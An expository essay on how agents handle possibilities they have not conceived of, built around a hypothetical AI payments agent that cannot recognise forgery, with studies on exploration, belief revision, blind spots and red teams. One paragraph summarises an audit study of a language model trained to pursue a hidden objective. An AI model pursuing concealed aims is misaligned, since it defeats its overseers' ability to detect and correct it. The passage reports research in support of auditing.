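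Some developers use explicit criteria to decide which risks to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as plausible, the risk must have an identifiable causal path to severe harm. These criteria are sensible for choosing among risks already proposed, but a hazard that nobody has thought of cannot meet them, because it has no identified path and no test to measure it.

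The evaluation therefore scores separately whether developers look for unknown risks, for example through open-ended attempts to find out what a new model might do. One framework received 0% on this. It provided for testing by human experts, but not explicitly to discover new kinds of risk, and it described no procedure for discovering them before release.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist of ways a safety case might fail. It applies the checklist to an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do a certain kind of harm, in this case help with cyberattacks. One entry is whether the developers have acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, which they can satisfy by adding one sentence and changing nothing else. To satisfy another, they have to identify at least one threat that nobody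 is discussing in the literature, which is harder because somebody has to find one.

The checklist also includes an instruction to make sure that the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible. This would be the most useful entry for the makers of the payments agent. They might write an inability argument that the agent will never forge an invoice because it has no concept of forgery, while the finance department argues that the company is protected against fraud because an AI system examines every invoice. Each argument could pass a review by itself, but someone who read them together would notice that the second depends on the agent recognising forgeries, which it could not do without a concept of forgery.

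## How an agent can find or allow for what it has not conceived

The payments agent's missing concept of forgery would matter much less if the agent could find the concept by itself, or at least notice that it lacked something. According to the repair claim, it can do neither. Whether that is true depends on whether the agent looks for what it is missing, how often looking succeeds, and who else can help.

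### Searching for an unknown action

The standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as having an unpaid invoice in front of it. It chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads with certain probabilities to a new state. Normally the agent knows all its actions from the start. In Halpern and colleagues' version, it knows only some of them but can "explore", which leaves the state unchanged and may make the agent aware of another action. A chess player explores by thinking, which takes time whether or not she finds a new move.

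Let D(1,t) be the chance that try number t finds a new action, given that one remains to be found and all earlier tries failed. This chance rises with t for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each spot she rules out leaves fewer to check. It probably falls for a mathematician looking for a proof, because she tries her best ideas first. It stays the same for an agent that tests possibilities at random from a fixed set.

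To get the chance of still having found nothing after t tries, one multiplies the chances that each try fails:

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)).

If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², most of the terms cancel and the product is (t+2)/(2(t+1)). If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), the product is 1/(t+1). The table compares these with a constant chance of 1%.

| Tries so far | Nothing found, D = 1/(t+1)² | Nothing found, D = 1/(t+1) | Nothing found, D = 1% |
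|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 99% |
| 19 | 52.5% | 5% | 83% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% | 37% |
| 299 | 50.2% | 0.3% | just under 5% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

With D = 1/(t+1)², the chance of failure stays above one half, so an agent that searched forever would still have only a 50% chance of finding the action. A constant D of 1% looks much less promising at first, but it eventually does better than both of the others.

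Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + ... diverges, meaning that it grows past any limit, the agent can learn to choose almost as well as if it had known every action from the beginning. If the sum converges to a finite total, as it does when D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², no method can guarantee this. The negative result assumes that no single try is certain to succeed, that the best possible reward is higher than anything the agent can get with the actions it knows, and that there are at least two states. With only one state, the relevant chance is D(j,t), the chance of finding any of the j missing actions.

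The negative result holds even for an agent that knows how many actions exist and how large the best reward is. Similarly, a mathematician may know how much prize money a proof would earn her and be no closer to finding the proof.

### Why an agent has to suspect a gap

These results apply only to an agent that explores, and exploring usually costs something. Suppose a better way of checking invoices would save the company £3,000 over the next year. The payments agent thinks there is a 10% chance that such a method exists and that, if it does, each try has a 1% chance of finding it. A try is worth about 0.1 × 0.01 × £3,000 = £3, so the agent should explore if a try costs less than that. After 299 failures, its estimate of the chance that the method exists should fall to about 0.5%, which makes another try worth about 16p.

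An agent that is unaware of its own unawareness takes its list of actions to be complete, so it never does this calculation. As far as it can tell, exploring would cost money and achieve nothing. Making such an agent better at searching would not help, because it has no reason to search.

The agent needs awareness of unawareness, which is an expectation that something is missing without any idea of what. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who have this expectation. They assign a probability to discovering consequences they cannot currently imagine, and a value to those consequences, although some may not exist. People who expect unknown consequences to be bad will presumably accept some loss to avoid unfamiliar situations, and those who expect them to be good will seek such situations out. The payments agent could therefore have a reason to explore before it has any idea of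 forgery.

### An algorithm that explores

Halpern and colleagues also provide an algorithm, URMAX, that learns near-optimal choices whenever this is possible. It extends an older algorithm, RMAX, which assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent has not tried often enough in a given state. The agent therefore keeps trying such actions until it has measured what they do. URMAX treats exploring as one more action to try. Once the agent has explored a state often enough, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent stops.

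The agent has explored a state often enough when the sum of the D values reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the risk of failure it accepts. With 10 states and a 5% risk, this is ln(800), or about 6.7. If D is a constant 1% per try, the agent needs 669 tries in each state. If D = 1/(t+1), it needs about 1,220. But if the sum grew only as fast as ln(1 + ln t), it would need roughly 10³⁴⁷ tries, making the guarantee useless in practice.

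URMAX can run without being given the number of states or actions. It starts with low guesses and raises them in each round. Between rounds, the agent uses the best policy it has found for long enough that the reward lost during further learning hardly affects its average reward. URMAX never finishes, because it has no way to detect when its guesses are high enough.

However, it does need to know D, and an agent that has missed a whole kind of action may have little idea how easy that kind is to find. An example in a longer version of the paper by Halpern and colleagues shows how serious this can be. Unusually, the chance of finding anything in this example is lower when more actions are missing. With j actions missing, the chance of having found nothing after t tries is j/(t+j). If the agent knows that it is missing at most 10 actions, 190 failures are fairly good evidence that none remains,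 since with all 10 missing it would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Without such a limit, the 190 failures might mean that 1,710 actions remain, since the agent would then have had a 90% chance of finding nothing.

### A robot that learned to walk backwards

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied URMAX to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away. Each action was a sequence of four target positions for its joints, and the whole sequence lasted about half a second. Nearly all such sequences made the robot fall, so Rong and colleagues treated it as unaware of those that moved it without a fall.

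The search ran three times, for 24 hours each. Two runs tested sequences at random, one with coarse joint positions and one with finer ones. In the third, the robot had hints from a human expert, including a sequence of movements resembling a human walk, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too.

| | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best average progress per action |
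|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, coarse positions | 16.8 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Random search, finer positions | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| Search with expert hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the best was to walk backwards. With hints, it found twice as many useful actions as it did when searching with finer positions, although it was choosing from 23 times as many possibilities. But each kind of search was run only once, and the expert had also changed how finely the ankles could move, so the improvement may not come entirely from the hints. When the expert gave bad hints, the robot did worse than with random search.

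Rong and colleagues explain why good advice should make such a difference. If a teacher keeps the chance of a discovery above some fixed level, no matter how many tries have failed, the search time depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones. This also makes the sum of the D values diverge.

A payments agent would find exploring much harder than the robot did. The robot learns at once whether it has fallen, and falling in a simulation does no harm, while the payments agent may not hear about a bad payment for a month. The model is also about actions the agent could take, whereas forgery is something another person does. The agent might discover by trial and error that ringing the number on the original contract prevents losses. But it still wouldn't know what this precaution was for, so it couldn't predict what a forger would try next.

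### What to believe after a discovery

Someone could also just tell the agent about forgery. The agent would then have to fit the new possibility in among its old beliefs, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover this. The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Under their rule, the odds between the old possibilities stay the same. If P stands for the agent's probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ for those after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B

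P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B).

For example, the agent thinks that a strange invoice is a mistake (60%) or a duplicate (40%). It then learns that people forge invoices and gives forgery a 10% probability of being the explanation. It splits the other 90% between mistake and duplicate in the same three-to-two ratio, so they get 54% and 36%.

The rule does not determine how much probability forgery should get, which is usually what matters most. After the flagged batch described earlier, for example, the agent was almost certain of duplicates. If it then hears about forgery and simply gives it 1%, it obeys the rule, because the old odds stay the same. It also obeys the rule if it works out what it would believe had it given forgery 1% before seeing the batch, but it then puts forgery at about 48%. With the losses used earlier, the agent should call the supplier if the chance of forgery is above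 about 2%, since it takes the other invoices to be duplicates. It would therefore pay after a quick check in the first case and call the supplier in the second. The second answer is better because the first ignores the evidence in the batch.

Even the part of the rule about old odds has counterexamples. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes two. In one, a visitor to the flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower, and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a ten-pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. He then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives a sensible response to each discovery, using illustrative figures.

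| The singer | Before | After | The coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 50% | 40% | Heads | 50% | 50% |
| Bob | 50% | 40% | Tails, with a lion | 50% | 40% |
| Another tenant | not considered | 20% | Tails, with Stonehenge | not considered | 10% |
| Any tenant | 50% | 60% | Any kind of tails | 50% | 50% |

The two stories have the same structure, but different odds should stay fixed in each. In the flat story, the odds between the landlord and Bob should stay fixed, while the odds between the landlord and "any tenant" should change. In the coin story, the odds between heads and "any kind of tails" should stay fixed, while the odds between heads and the lion should change. Someone who kept all the old odds fixed would have to give the new possibility a probability of zero. So the right response depends on what the possibilities are about, not just on the old probabilities.

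Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give simpler counterexamples. In one, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning his surprise birthday party. The suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although he had already considered both possibilities.

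A natural reply is that the man first becomes aware of the party and keeps his old odds, then reasons about what it implies and changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since he learns nothing between the two steps that would justify the change. They consider limiting the rule to cases where the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. Mahtani shows that the restricted rule gives the right result for the singer but not for the coin, because it would still keep the odds between heads and the lion fixed and so make heads less likely than tails.

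Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but in his account an agent first works out how the new possibility fits in with the old ones, and only then assigns probabilities. This seems right for the coin, where the onlooker has to realise that Stonehenge is a kind of tails before any rule about odds can help him. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment, because becoming aware of something means distinguishing possibilities that one had lumped together. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that arguments that support the same response to evidence support different responses to new possibilities.

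Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have an attitude to a possibility before they consciously think of it. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would hardly be surprised by another tenant, while a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. The difference must come from something they already believed. If so, an agent may already have a probability for a new possibility when it first thinks of it. This could apply to a language model that has most of the idea of forgery and only needs a reminder. But Mahtani does not extend her explanation to radically new concepts, and forgery would be one for an agent with no representation of it.

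Revising its beliefs also comes too late if the agent has already committed itself. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post about advanced AI systems, warns that a system might make a disastrous commitment because its initial hypotheses left out something important. For example, if a payments agent promised to pay every supplier within an hour and only later learned of forgery, it might have to break the promise or pay the forger.

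### Estimating the gap from past surprises

An agent can use its own records to get some idea of how much it has yet to see, without being told what it is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the company has recorded 200 payment problems, and 12 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

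This works because the next problem should be about as likely to be new as a problem picked at random from the 200 would be to someone who had seen only the other 199. The picked problem would be new to that person only if it was one of the 12 that happened once, and the chance of that is 6%. The figure is rough, because chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such problems, which would give 4% or 8%.

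The method assumes that future problems come from the same source as past ones, with the same frequencies. This is roughly true of misprints and broken scanners, but it may not be true of a forger. If he knows which frauds the company has already caught, he can choose one that it has never seen. His next attempt is then almost certain to be new, however low the estimate is. He can also lower the estimate by arranging for 200 more problems of the most ordinary kind. It then falls from 12/200, or 6%, to 12/400, or 3%, although the company is missing just as much as before.

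If the agent files every forged invoice as a duplicate, the estimate misses forgery, as does the count of unlisted losses described earlier. With this estimate, each misfiled forgery also makes the record look more complete. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of problem would do, and a 6% chance of an unfamiliar misprint calls for different precautions from a 6% chance of losing the whole payment.

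### The failures of past scientists

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford drew a similar inference from the history of science. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time at least as well as the ones they held. He inferred that present-day scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives to their theories. Ruling out every known rival therefore doesn't show that a theory is true, because the true one may not have been thought of yet.

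One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the next generation. His proposal assumed that a parent's body produces the child's characteristics. Darwin did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. The evidence available to him fitted that idea too, and later biologists adopted it.

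Many philosophers think the comparison with past scientists is too pessimistic, because there are far more scientists now and they have better methods. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so most of it is recent, and that the best-established theories have changed little during this time. If so, a few failures in the 19th century may be poor evidence about theories that have survived much more testing. Stanford has answered that modern science also discourages radical alternatives, because researchers depend on grants and peer approval. Adding researchers will not help much if they all have good reasons to explore the same ideas.

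Another reply is that important parts of old theories often survive. Darwin was right, for instance, that something material passes from parent to child. This is a good reason to believe parts of current science, but an agent planning for danger may need the part that is missing. The payments agent could be right about nearly everything in the company's accounts and still lose £10,000 to a forger.

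Stanford's argument also suggests a record an agent could keep. Each time auditors discover the real cause of a loss, the agent notes whether it had that cause on its list when the loss happened. If 6 of the last 40 causes were not on the list, the agent has reason to assign about 15% probability to causes it has not thought of whenever it investigates a new loss. That figure would justify exploring and keeping a catch-all hypothesis. This works only if the auditors, like Darwin's critics, know more than the agent does about at least some of the cases. A new agent has no record of its own, and borrowing one from a human accounts department would probably make its estimate too low, because nobody had kept the idea of forgery from the accountants.

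### Corrections and expert advice

A person who watches the agent can show it where its model fails. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this when an agent has learned in a simulation that leaves out something important. A self-driving car might learn on simulated roads without ambulances and then treat a real ambulance like any other vehicle. A person either demonstrates the task or corrects the agent when it makes a mistake. The method uses this feedback to train a separate model that predicts the situations in which the agent is likely to be wrong.

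In tests on two simple video games, the method predicted blind spots better than the alternatives Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried. The agent could also avoid errors by using the predictions to decide when to ask for help. The payments agent might learn from a clerk's corrections that its decisions are unreliable when an invoice has a new account number and an urgent deadline. It could then pass all such invoices to her without understanding what they have in common. This would protect the company from the kinds of forgery the clerk had already caught, but perhaps not from a new kind that looks different.

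Corrections also require someone to see the rare cases. If 1% of invoices fall into a blind spot and the clerk reviews 50 at random, she has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. She might do better by choosing invoices that look odd to her, since she can notice things the agent cannot.

An expert can go further and name the action or fact that the agent is missing. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, studied an agent that learns partly by trying things and partly from an expert. When the expert tells the agent that a different action would have been better, that action may be new to the agent, which then adds it to its model. Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent eventually learns to behave optimally, even if it was initially unaware of actions or facts essential for success. In their experiments, the agent learned faster when it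 kept what it already knew after each discovery instead of starting again. This supports the idea behind reverse Bayesianism that a discovery should leave unrelated beliefs unchanged, even if no simple rule identifies which beliefs are unrelated.

The guarantee assumes that the expert knows what the agent lacks and is willing to share it, and that the agent can use the advice. As the experiments on filtered language models showed, a system that lacks only facts can often use advice at once, but one that lacks the concept would have to learn it first.

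### Red teams and premortems

Organisations can also ask a red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, to look for gaps. A red team has an advantage over a reviewer with a checklist because it succeeds by finding something the planners left out. In 2002, during a large American war game called Millennium Challenge, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He attacked the American fleet with missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships. He had found a serious gap, but the organisers put the ships back in the game and restricted what he could do for the rest of it, which ruled out his best action.

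*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic on how well outsiders can find a flaw they know exists. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This is encouraging for companies that give their red teams full access, but a team testing the payments agent would not know in advance that the agent was missing anything.

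A premortem takes less effort. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007 as a meeting in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly, and each writes down why. The managers of the payments agent might imagine that it is next December and the company has lost £1 million. Because the exercise assumes that the plan failed, nobody has to seem disloyal by raising the possibility.

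Klein supported the premortem with a claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The claim comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which did not test whether the reasons were correct. The experimenters asked people to explain invented events, so they could study only how many reasons people gave and of what kind. The benefit also seems to have come from treating the event as certain rather than from looking back on it. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did. Less confidence is useful if the plan is poor, but the experiment did not show that people who had done a premortem made better plans.

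Premortems seem best suited to the problem in the fault-tree experiment, where mechanics neglected causes they knew because the diagram left them out. Asking why the car failed to start could remind them of the ignition system. But people who had never heard of forgery could imagine losing £1 million just as vividly and still think only of typing errors, duplicates and a broken computer.

### When the helpers share the gap

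Adding reviewers improves the chance of finding a missing possibility only if they overlook different things. If three reviewers each overlook 20% of the important scenarios, and their oversights are independent, all three will overlook only 0.8%. But if 15% of the scenarios are missing from the training they all had, and none of them can think of those scenarios, the three together will overlook just over 15%, even though each still overlooks 20% in total. Adding more reviewers with the same training cannot reduce that below 15%.

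In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so several programmers made mistakes in the same places.

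Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a reason not to treat agreement as independent evidence when one language model checks another, though a multiple-choice error is not the same as a missing concept.

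A second system trained on the same filtered text as the payments agent will probably approve the same forged invoices if it is asked to review the agent's decisions. A system trained on unfiltered text, or a clerk who has dealt with fraud, would be a better reviewer.
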